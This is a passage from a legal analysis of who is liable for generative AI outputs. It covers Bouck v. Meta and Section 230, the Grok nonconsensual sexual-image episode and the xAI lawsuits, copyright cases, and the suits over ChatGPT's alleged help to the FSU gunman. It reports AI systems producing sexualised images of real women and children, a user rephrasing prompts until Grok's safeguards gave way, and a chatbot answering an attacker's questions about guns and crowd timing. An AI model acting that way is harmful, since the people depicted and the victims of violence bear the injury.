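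Seeborg was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that the complaint was true. Nobody had yet proved which tools the scammers used or which sentences the AI wrote. The complaint's 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisement suggest automated variation, but they don't show who wrote the false promises. The Reuters test shows only what the tool could write for a reporter. If discovery had shown that the scammers wrote every lie themselves and used AI only to change backgrounds, Meta could have raised its Section 230 defence again with better facts.

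Seeborg ruled for Meta the same day in a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta. The plaintiffs, financial professionals whose likenesses scammers had used, alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg regarded those algorithms as neutral tools that the scammers used. Goldman (2026) compares the two rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* and suggests that Bouck could be read to mean that Section 230 has little application when a model outputs something new, but may still apply when it repeats a user's or a source's words verbatim.

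On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the investors' success, Seeborg dismissed Bouck under SLUSA, a 1998 securities statute. SLUSA bars large class actions that use state law to complain of false statements connected with trades in listed securities. To defeat Section 230, the plaintiffs had to allege that Meta helped make the false statements, but that allegation meant the case was about false statements that led people to buy shares. They can still sue under federal securities law.

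It also weakens the March ruling as a precedent. A federal trial court's decision binds no other court, and the judge who issued this one later found that the court had no jurisdiction over the case. Another judge dismissed two similar suits, Daigneau and Irving, on the same ground in July. *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reports appeals in two related cases, apparently these. Those appeals concern securities law, so they may never reach Section 230. No appeal in Bouck itself has been publicly reported. SLUSA would not stop a victim from suing alone, or a group that invested in something other than listed securities.

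### How much the user supplies

Under the material contribution test, the outcome for the scam advertisement depends on where the false promise came from, so the same model can count as a material contributor for one request and not for the next.

| What the user supplies | What the model does | Likely result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| A finished advertisement, including the celebrity's false promise | Corrects the spelling or translates it | Protection is likely, because the falsehood is the user's |
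| The celebrity's name and the promise that money will double | Writes persuasive copy around them | Disputed, and Bouck points against protection for new false lines |
| A request for an exciting advertisement for an investment club | Invents the guaranteed return or the endorsement | Protection is unlikely, because the provider's system supplied the falsehood |

The original request belongs in the middle row. Meta would argue that the celebrity and the promise make the advertisement fraudulent, that the user supplied both, and that the model's additions are only embellishment. Under Bouck, each new false statement counts as the company's own, and "our proven system" is false if there is no system. But a plaintiff would still have to connect the loss to the lines the model added. An investor who acted only because of the celebrity's promise would have trouble doing so, since the user supplied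 that promise.

Even light editing can move a request from the top row to the bottom. If a user writes that an investment "could double" and asks for a punchier version, the model might write "will double". That change resembles deleting the "not" in the Roommates.com example.

The sexual image is harder for the provider to defend. The user uploads an ordinary photograph and asks for nudity, and the model makes the part that injures the woman. The user's purpose was unlawful from the start, but the unlawful content is the picture, which the user didn't make. If the user posts the picture on a social network run by a separate company, that company can still use Section 230 because it only hosts what the user uploaded. A company that both generates the picture and runs the network can use that defence only for hosting, if at all.

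### Contributor or creator

Baran and colleagues object that Seeborg decided more than necessary. The judge could have held only that Meta's tools contributed materially to the scammers' advertisements. They argue that by calling some of the language Meta's creation, Seeborg also made direct liability possible. An accomplice claim requires proof that the helper knew of the wrong or intended it, but the creator of a false advertisement may be directly liable. The Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, doesn't require intent, for example. On their reading, a plaintiff would need to show only that the platform provided the tool that generated the advertisement.

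The difference in fault is large, but the conclusion goes too far. Section 230 puts "creation" and "development" in the same definition, and a company that does either loses only a defence. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of some other claim. In Bouck that claim was aiding and abetting, so the plaintiffs had to prove knowledge whether the judge used "creation" or "development". Defrauded consumers also generally can't sue under the Lanham Act, because it protects commercial interests in sales or reputation. A celebrity whose name is used to sell the scam might have a better claim.

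Meta used the creation theory to obtain the June dismissal, but plaintiffs might use the same theory against it under federal securities law. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* raises the possibility that a platform could be the "maker" of a fraudulent statement, and so primarily liable for it. The Supreme Court defines a maker as whoever has ultimate authority over the statement. An advertiser who reads and approves the copy probably keeps that authority. If the software assembles and publishes variations that the advertiser never sees, the platform's defense is much weaker.

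### A defence to liability

The Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, although companies have often called it an immunity. Thousands of plaintiffs, including state attorneys general, allege that Meta's platforms addict children. When the trial judge let many of their claims proceed, Meta appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 protected it from the trial itself. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen rejected that argument on 10 August 2026. A defendant that loses on Section 230 must therefore normally wait for a final judgment before appealing.

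Meta's best textual argument relied on subsection (e)(3), under which "no cause of action may be brought" that conflicts with the statute. Nguyen read this as a rule about which law prevails when state and federal law conflict. When Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, it uses plain language, as in an antitrust exemption that grants "immunity from suit". The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. The opinion doesn't change the scope of Section 230 or concern generated content.

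Many AI providers are based in the western states. A provider there that loses a motion like Meta's in Bouck will usually have to hand over internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court considers Section 230. A trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge in the addiction cases refused to. More cases will probably settle, and guidance from appeals courts will come later. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that services will respond by removing lawful speech or filtering it in advance.

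### Claims the statute never bars

Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors were able to bring the Backpage case. They could also charge an AI provider as an accomplice even if a court considered every output to be the user's content. The exception for state criminal cases covers only sex trafficking, so Florida's attorney general, who has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, may have to show that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own content. Victims can't use the federal exception in civil suits. In Force v. Facebook (2019), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it doesn't cover civil claims under anti-terrorism law.

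Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, and appeals courts disagree about its scope. In Hepp v. Facebook (2021), the Third Circuit let a television newsreader sue over a dating advertisement that used her photograph, because it treated the state-law right to control one's likeness as intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit counts only federal intellectual property law. The celebrity in the scam advertisement, and possibly the woman in the sexual image, could therefore avoid Section 230 in Pennsylvania but not in California.

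### Chatbots and Congress

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers the answers of a general-purpose chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that there were no rulings on AI-generated content, and that Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, had not raised the defence in a case over harm to a minor. Bouck concerned an advertising tool, not a chatbot. Some decisions protect companies that use AI for other purposes. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), in which a California federal judge held that a platform kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. That is consistent with Bouck, since deciding whether to remove a user's post adds nothing to the post.

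Congress could settle the matter with a short amendment. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Its wording was broad enough to cover a forum that used AI to correct its users' grammar. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed a full repeal of Section 230 that would take effect after two years. Nguyen's August 2026 list of exceptions to Section 230 still included none for AI. Repeal would hurt social networks far more than chatbot providers, which may never have had protection for what their models write.

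## Principal or accessory: who commits the act

A provider that loses Section 230's protection is still liable only if someone shows that it committed a wrong or helped with one. An accomplice claim also requires a principal who committed the wrong. In Thornton v Mitchell (1940), an English bus conductor signalled to the driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus struck two pedestrians. The magistrates cleared the driver of careless driving but convicted the conductor of aiding and abetting it. The High Court quashed the conductor's conviction because the driver had committed no offence for him to aid.

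The attack question and the scam advertisement have obvious principals, the gunman and the fraudster. The sexual image is harder because generating the picture may itself be the wrong. The user may make it, with the model as a tool. The provider may make it at the user's request, in which case the provider is responsible for its own act and accomplice law does not apply. Or both may make it.

Who commits the act depends partly on the verb in the rule. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image, including a computer-generated one, of an identifiable adult without consent. A user who generates such an image and keeps it doesn't commit that offence. Federal law on child sexual abuse material also covers producing it. The maker and the publisher of a single image can therefore be different people.

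### Innocent agency

A person who commits a crime through someone who is not culpable is the principal, under a doctrine called innocent agency. In R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a five-year-old later gave the baby a fatal dose. The English judges held the mother guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself. American federal law similarly punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly.

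The criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy suggested in 2010 that courts could treat an AI system as the innocent agent of whoever programs or uses it. The result is often sensible, since a user who deliberately orders a sexual picture of a real woman shouldn't escape liability because software drew it. But the doctrine is about people, such as a nurse tricked into giving a patient poison. She could have committed murder, and was innocent only because she didn't know what was in the bottle. A model can't be culpable, so asking whether it was innocent makes little sense.

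If the model is merely an instrument, a court needs no special doctrine. The user is the principal, just as the person who fires a gun is, and the instrument's state of mind is irrelevant. But unlike a gun, an image model adds to its user's choice by supplying the pose, the body and sometimes the nudity. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a complaint against the companies behind Grok, the city cites a reporter who received topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for her clothes to be removed. It would be odd to call that the reporter's act, performed with a tool.

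The provider fits the role of innocent agent better than the model does. A user who deceives a company into making an unlawful picture is roughly like the mother, and the company is like the nurse. The comparison holds only while the company really is ignorant. A nurse who suspected poison and gave the dose anyway could be guilty along with the mother.

### Why the model cannot be the principal

Present law cannot treat the model itself as the wrongdoer. Criminal and civil statutes apply to persons, which in federal law normally means human beings and companies, but not software. A model has no assets to pay damages, and courts have no means of punishing it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied the same idea to AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. It held that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, a person, not the agent,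 does the "accessing". That ruling interprets one verb in one statute, but a court could easily read "make" or "publish" the same way. This leaves the user and the company as the possible wrongdoers.

In civil cases, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. A provider sued in California over a sexual image can therefore still argue that the user was at fault.

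These rules can leave a case with no principal. Suppose a user asks for an innocent holiday picture of a friend, the model returns a nude, and nobody at the company wanted or expected it. The user had no wrongful intent and the model is not a person, so there is no crime for the provider to have aided. The friend would have to sue the provider for its own conduct, such as a careless design.

### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

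Grok has an account on X, the social network that belongs to the same corporate group as xAI. A user who saw a woman's photograph there could tag the account, ask for a change, and receive the altered picture as a public reply. xAI opened the feature to all X users on 24 December 2025, according to *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (Berger Montague, 2026), a class action complaint filed in San José. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Users had asked it to undress women and children or to pose them sexually.

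The best-known estimate, about three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images the account posted between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which probably showed children. Scaled up, that gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

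The sample is easily large enough for the first figure. The second rests on 101 pictures, so chance alone could put it off by about a fifth in either direction, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. The definition of "sexualised" was also broad and included people in swimwear or underwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the researchers did not look at the prompts. Their total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented ones, and it can't show who consented. The number of unlawful pictures must be smaller than the estimated three million sexualised ones. However, the sample left out images that users generated privately in Grok's app and on its website.

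Other counts suggest that the scale is right. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41% of the total, were sexualised pictures of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of its sample of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

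xAI responded in stages. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, which reduced the volume but kept the feature. About a week later X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though the app and website still produced sexual content. The San José plaintiffs allege that the second restriction applied only in some countries and did nothing in the United States. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere opened investigations or ordered restrictions of their own.

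Baltimore also argues that the companies admitted to "lapses in safeguards" in posts from Grok's account. One post, which called the pictures of minors "isolated cases", ends with its own character count, which suggests that the model wrote it rather than a spokesperson. Such a post is weak evidence of what the company knew, for the same reason as the chatbot's confessions in Starbuck's case.

### The suits against xAI

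The reported rulings in the four main US suits concern where the cases should be heard, whether plaintiffs may stay anonymous and whether to grant urgent relief, and none decides who made a picture.

The San José plaintiffs treat xAI as both maker and publisher. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that one of them, a South Carolina woman, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found an altered version posted publicly the next day. Their most useful allegation concerns the standing instructions that xAI published for Grok, which included the words "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions imposed some. A separate safety instruction prohibited child sexual abuse material but, they say, didn't forbid deepfakes of adult women. If that is right, people at xAI decided in advance what the system would do with such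 requests, much as OpenAI's staff did for neutral questions about violence. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge declined on 28 September 2026 to pause the case or move it to Texas.

Three Tennessee teenagers sued in California in March. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes an amended complaint from July, with five plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, maker of the image model Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of producing child sexual abuse material, which would make the companies principals. The complaint also accuses them of benefiting from sex trafficking ventures, which is closer to a claim of taking part in someone else's wrong, and adds claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance. One plaintiff says her stepfather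 used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph taken when she was about 11.

The production claim is harder to make against Stability AI. The plaintiffs say the perpetrator in Tennessee used a phone app that relied on Stability AI's tools. The company generally can't see what people ask of a model they have downloaded, so it looks more like a supplier than a maker. xAI's position could also vary, since the plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) allege that it profited both from its own service and from licensing to third-party apps.

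Baltimore sued in a Maryland state court on 24 March. The city argues that short prompts are enough to get a sexual picture, so "Grok itself functions as the creator of these images". Legally, this must mean that the companies are the creators, because Grok can't be. But the city's claim doesn't depend on who created the images. The city alleges that the companies misled residents by promising that their rules banned such pictures, and a false promise is the companies' own wrong.

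Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over nude pictures of her, including some that showed her as a child. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. The New York judge sent her case to Texas and then refused to delay the move while her petition to the appeals court was pending, Mealey's reported in July (*Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). In August, xAI asked the Texas court to keep its own suit alive (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms have no bearing on her claim, which concerns images of her made without her consent and not her own use of the platform. That seems right in principle, because whether she agreed to a Texas court has little bearing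 on whether xAI made the pictures.

### xAI v. Harwood

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man criminally charged with sexually exploiting minors. It was probably the first suit by an AI company against a user over the outputs of the company's own system. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false names and that Grok's safeguards blocked his requests. The company says he then kept altering the prompts until Grok turned ordinary photographs into sexual ones, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quotes the complaint's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

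On this theory, the company forbade the picture and built a barrier against it, so the user who got past it is the only wrongdoer. xAI is like the nurse in the poisoning case. The complaint opens with Musk's January warning that people who make illegal content with Grok will face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". But someone who uploads a picture already has it, and the network only stores and shows it. Harwood allegedly had ordinary photographs and needed xAI's system to make them sexual. Musk's comparison treats xAI as a host, but whether it is one is the point in dispute.

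A win for xAI wouldn't establish the theory, because the claims rest on its terms of service and a judgment would bind Harwood and xAI but not the people in the pictures. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the clause xAI relies on, in which users promise to cover the company's losses and legal costs from third-party claims. Such a clause is useful to a company because a third party might win. Techdirt also notes that no victim of Harwood's appeared to have sued xAI, so there may be little for Harwood to repay.

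The contract has weaknesses too. In August 2026 a federal judge in San José held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen did not give a user clear enough notice of the terms to form a contract (PPC Land, 2026). That case, Skaggs v. X.AI, involved a different user and a privacy claim, and another judge could see Harwood's sign-ups differently. If Texas law governs, the contract must also state expressly that the customer will pay for the company's own negligence, and the quoted clause doesn't mention negligence.

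The theory is most persuasive when the user tells a convincing lie. Suppose a user sends a photograph with a forged consent form, and the provider has safeguards that any careful person would have expected to work. The user has used the provider, and it is hard to see what the provider did wrong.

Rephrasing a request is a weaker kind of deception. By xAI's account, its system had already refused Harwood because of what he was asking for. A nurse who twice recognised the poison, then gave the third bottle because the mother described it differently, would not seem innocent. xAI can fairly reply that a filter isn't a nurse, and that its employees may never have seen the refusals. That answers the claim that xAI had guilty knowledge, but it doesn't show that the user alone made the picture.

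xAI's enforcement figures are similarly double-edged. The company says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is substantial work against abuse, and also evidence of how often users attempted it. In the case of the Wyoming stepfather, the plaintiffs allege that xAI sent a single report, left out the generated images and didn't give investigators his IP address.

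Most importantly, the theory barely applies to what happened in January. KQED reports that users gave plain instructions such as "Remove her clothes" and Grok's account published the results. Those users did not bypass any safeguards. Even if a court accepts everything xAI says about Harwood, the San José plaintiffs can argue that the system produced their pictures while working as its owner had set it up.

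### Who makes a copy

Copyright courts have argued for decades about who commits the act, because the law distinguishes people who copy a work from people who help others copy it. Many American courts require "volitional conduct", meaning that a direct infringer must do something beyond owning the machine that causes the particular copy. In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008), the cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use a photocopier, as opposed to one whose employees make copies on request.

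On that approach, the user who types the prompt is the maker, and the provider can only be an accessory. But the rule has limits. In American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company streaming broadcast television performed the programmes itself, although its equipment acted only when a subscriber asked. Justice Scalia, dissenting, defended the volitional test but accepted that a video-on-demand service, unlike a copy shop, chooses the content. An image model falls between the two, because the provider doesn't choose the picture in advance but the user has no original to copy.

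A Munich court of first instance held the provider responsible in GEMA v. OpenAI, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics from nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that the users who entered the prompts were responsible for the outputs. The judges disagreed because OpenAI had selected the training data and was responsible for the model's design and for its memorising the songs, and because the model determined the words. A court might decide differently if a user tricked a model into reciting lyrics, since the judges stressed how simple the prompts were.

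A week earlier, the English High Court had dealt with a similar argument in Getty Images v. Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its copyright claim over outputs during the trial, so the judge didn't decide who made the copies. But some early outputs of Stable Diffusion carried distorted versions of Getty's trade-marked watermarks. Stability AI argued that users controlled the outputs through their prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stability AI itself was using the marks, since the watermarks came from training data it controlled and users hadn't asked for them. She found infringement in only a few instances, and Getty lost most of the case.

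In 2025, a Hungarian court put the same question to the EU Court of Justice in Like Company v. Google, a case about a press publisher's articles and Google's chatbot. It asked, among other things, whether the provider reproduces an article when the chatbot displays the article's text after a user refers to it in a prompt. The Court of Justice has final authority on that question in the EU, so its answer binds courts like the one in Munich.

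These cases apply only partly to the sexual image. The lyrics and watermarks came from material the provider chose for training, whereas the woman's face comes from a photograph the user supplied, and the model adds the naked body. Neither contribution would injure her in the same way without the other, which is a good reason to say that the user and the provider both make the picture. Liability for copying also generally requires no fault, so identifying who made the copy almost settles the case. For sexual images, a criminal court in particular will usually also need to find knowledge or intent.

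It is clearer who published the January pictures. When a user on X asked for one, xAI's system posted it from Grok's own account, so the company carried out the last step, publication. A user of the private app who sends a picture to friends carries out that step alone. The difference matters most under laws that make it an offence to "publish" such pictures, although prosecutors would still have to show that xAI did so knowingly.

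### Making the supply itself the wrong

Legislators can avoid deciding whether the provider or the user makes an image by prohibiting what the provider undoubtedly does, which is supply the tool. Minnesota's law on "nudification", in force since 1 August 2026, bans offering AI tools that make such pictures, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. A California law takes the accomplice approach and covers those who knowingly help with sexual deepfakes.

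xAI is challenging Minnesota's law in federal court. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it while the case continues, a ruling described in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Frank relied on the harm the pictures cause and on xAI's delay in suing, and left the constitutional objections for later. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes the order's description of the law as a ban on "the provision of AI tools to users who create such images". In that phrase the users are the creators, and the provider is liable all the same.

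## Substantial assistance

Minnesota can enforce its ban without proving that xAI helped any particular user. Where no such statute applies, a victim who sues a provider as the user's accomplice must prove that the provider helped the user and that the help was substantial.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

American courts usually start with section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that rule, a person is liable for another's tort if they know the other's conduct is a breach of duty and give "substantial assistance or encouragement to the other so to conduct himself".

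The leading case is Halberstam v. Welch, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1983. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, broke into the home of Michael Halberstam, a doctor, and shot him dead. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, had lived with him for five years while the burglaries made them rich. She took no part in the break-ins, but she kept the inventories and accounts, typed letters to the buyers of the stolen goods and handled their payments. The court held her liable for the killing, even though she knew nothing of this burglary and had never wanted anyone hurt. It reasoned that she knew she was helping with some kind of property crime, and that violence is a foreseeable risk of burgling houses at night.

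To decide whether her help was substantial, the judges looked at six factors. They took five from the Restatement's commentary and added duration themselves:

- the nature of the act that the defendant assisted
- the amount and kind of assistance
- whether the defendant was present at the time of the tort
- the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer
- the defendant's state of mind
- how long the assistance lasted

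Hamilton's absence from the scene was the only factor in her favour. Bookkeeping is harmless in most households, but Welch's business depended on turning stolen goods into money, so Hamilton's bookkeeping was the kind of help he needed.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

In 2016 Congress allowed victims of international terrorism to sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attack, and it named Halberstam as the model for such claims. The Supreme Court interpreted that statute in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). A gunman acting for Islamic State had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017, and the family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money, that the companies' algorithms had recommended its material to receptive users,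 and that the companies had removed too little of it.

The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that the six factors help a court decide whether the defendant "consciously and culpably" took part in the wrong and tried to make it succeed, and are not a checklist. Knowledge and assistance work on a sliding scale, so weaker proof of one demands stronger proof of the other. Someone who gives a great deal of direct help might be liable on thinner evidence of what they knew, while someone who provides a routine service at a distance would be liable only on strong evidence that they meant to help.

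The companies were at the far end of that scale. They treated Islamic State like any other user, and their algorithms matched all content with the users likely to watch it. Thomas compared the platforms to mobile phones and email, which criminals also use without making the provider an accomplice. The family hadn't alleged that the gunman used the platforms to plan the attack. They mostly complained that the companies had failed to remove accounts, and a failure to act counts as assistance only if the defendant had a duty to act. The Court left open whether a business could be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would itself be culpable.

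In Taamneh, the Supreme Court interpreted one federal statute, so the decision doesn't bind courts applying Florida or California tort law. But the Court drew its reasoning from the common law and applied similar reasoning to gun makers in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), so state courts will probably consider Taamneh.

### The three requests on the six factors

The table assumes a hosted chatbot and a single request that no employee reads. "For" means that the factor points towards the provider's liability.

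| Factor | Attack question | Scam advertisement | Sexual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Mixed | For | For |
| Amount and kind of help | Against | For | For |
| Presence | Against | Against | For |
| Relation to the user | Against | Against | Against |
| State of mind | Against | Against | Mixed |
| Duration | Against | Against | Against |

**Nature of the act.** The Halberstam court suggested that less help should be enough when the wrong is worse, and a mass shooting is among the worst wrongs. But the court also asked what kind of help the wrong requires, and a gunman hardly needs to be told when a building is busy. An advertising fraud does need persuasive text, and in the case of the sexual image, the model produces the image itself.

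**Amount and kind of help.** The AI gives the user a few public facts in response to the attack question, but most of the finished advertisement or picture in response to the other two requests.

**Presence.** The shooting and the sale of the fake investment take place outside the provider's service. The provider's computers generate the image, and on X the company's own account also published it.

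**Relation to the user.** All three users are customers on ordinary terms. Hamilton shared a home and a fortune with Welch.

**State of mind.** Even an employee who read the attack question would learn nothing from it. The scam advertisement contains a warning sign, but nobody has seen it. The entry for the image is mixed because of the San José plaintiffs' allegations about Grok's standing instructions.

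**Duration.** Each reply takes seconds. Months of conversation with one user would change this entry.

After Taamneh, a court would weigh help and knowledge together rather than simply add up the columns. The claim over the attack question fails because there is little help and no guilty knowledge to make up for it. The sexual image is the strongest accomplice claim, if the provider isn't already liable as the maker. The scam advertisement would be the real test of the sliding scale, because it combines a lot of help with very little knowledge. Bouck was an easier case because the investors alleged both knowledge on Meta's part and AI-written copy.

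### An answer written for one person

The entries for amount and kind of help are based on the assumption that writing something for a user is more than running a platform. Providers can argue that Taamneh rules out that assumption. YouTube's recommendations were also tailored to each viewer's history, but the Court still regarded them as one system that treated everyone alike. Similarly, a chatbot applies one model to everybody, and a gunman who asks when a building is busy gets the same answer as a tourist. If tailoring were enough to make a company an active helper, a map application would be assisting every robber who asked it for directions to a bank.

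Plaintiffs have a good reply, which is that a chatbot's provider supplies something new directly to the person who commits the wrong, whereas the platforms carried videos that Islamic State had made itself. Supplying an answer is an act rather than a failure to remove something, and the answer may concern the very attack that injured the plaintiff, a link that Alassaf's family could not show. Plaintiffs might add that a chatbot doesn't treat all content alike, because its developers trained it to refuse some requests. A court should be wary of this argument, since it would penalise safeguards as the Prodigy ruling penalised moderation.

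The plaintiffs seem right that a written answer is active help. But a reference librarian also tailors answers to each reader, and nobody considers the librarian an accomplice unless the librarian has some awareness of what the reader is planning. Tailoring therefore strengthens the proof of assistance but not the proof of culpability.

Assistance matters more when the request reveals the user's purpose. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT crafted a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband and get away with it. If a provider did supply such a plan, it could hardly defend itself by saying that it offers everyone the same service, because no honest customer would request one.

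### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The plaintiffs identify him as Phoenix Ikner, a student there who had used ChatGPT for months. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Elizabeth Mall, a bystander whom the gunman shot, sued in July. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* names the same defendants as Mall's, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, a student who survived being shot, sued in August. Florida has also brought a civil suit in state court, separate from its criminal investigation. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports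 that the state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters.

The plaintiffs rely on chat logs that Florida investigators obtained. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) and Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describe largely the same help. ChatGPT allegedly identified guns from photographs and explained how they worked, said when the student union was busiest, discussed how much press coverage shootings attract, and described what would follow a shooting on campus, including what would happen to the gunman.

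Only some plaintiffs call this aiding and abetting. In the original complaint, Joshi accuses ChatGPT of something close to conspiring with Ikner, but sues OpenAI for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment (supplying something to a person likely to misuse it) and wrongful death. Mall adds a count of aiding and abetting a battery. She alleges that OpenAI actually knew of the plan from the chat logs or was wilfully blind to it, and that the answers about guns, timing and publicity were substantial assistance.

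Some of the descriptions go further than the quoted conversations. Mall says that ChatGPT advised Ikner on when a shooting would have the greatest effect. In the exchange that Joshi quotes, Ikner only asks when the student union is busiest, and the reply mentions meals, socialising and weekly events. His question is almost word for word the attack question. The answers about publicity are harder to defend as neutral, because he was asking about the consequences of a shooting at his own university.

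The plaintiffs' theories are also in tension. To bring ChatGPT within product liability law, Joshi alleges that every copy is uniform and that OpenAI does not customise it. But an accomplice claim is stronger if the help was individual, so Mall stresses the memory feature, which allowed ChatGPT to draw on past conversations and adapt its replies to each user. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a uniform system can produce individual answers, but OpenAI could still quote Joshi's in support of its own reading of Taamneh, especially if the judge had accepted it for the product liability claim.

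### Criminal use of factual information

OpenAI has denied any wrongdoing in "this terrible crime", PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports. In September 2026 it asked the court to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it moved to dismiss three of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, its position is that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The company also relies on the First Amendment, an argument Chabba's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on either motion had become public by early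 December 2026.

Accomplice law has no general exception for true statements. A bank clerk who tells robbers when the vault opens gives them only an accurate fact, but is an accomplice if the clerk knows why they are asking. The argument that OpenAI supplied only factual information is appealing because people commit crimes with train timetables and weather forecasts, and the suppliers could not operate if they were liable for every use. But a timetable's publisher is protected because it doesn't know of the plan and gives everyone the same timetable. The factual-information argument therefore depends on OpenAI's other claim, that it couldn't have known.

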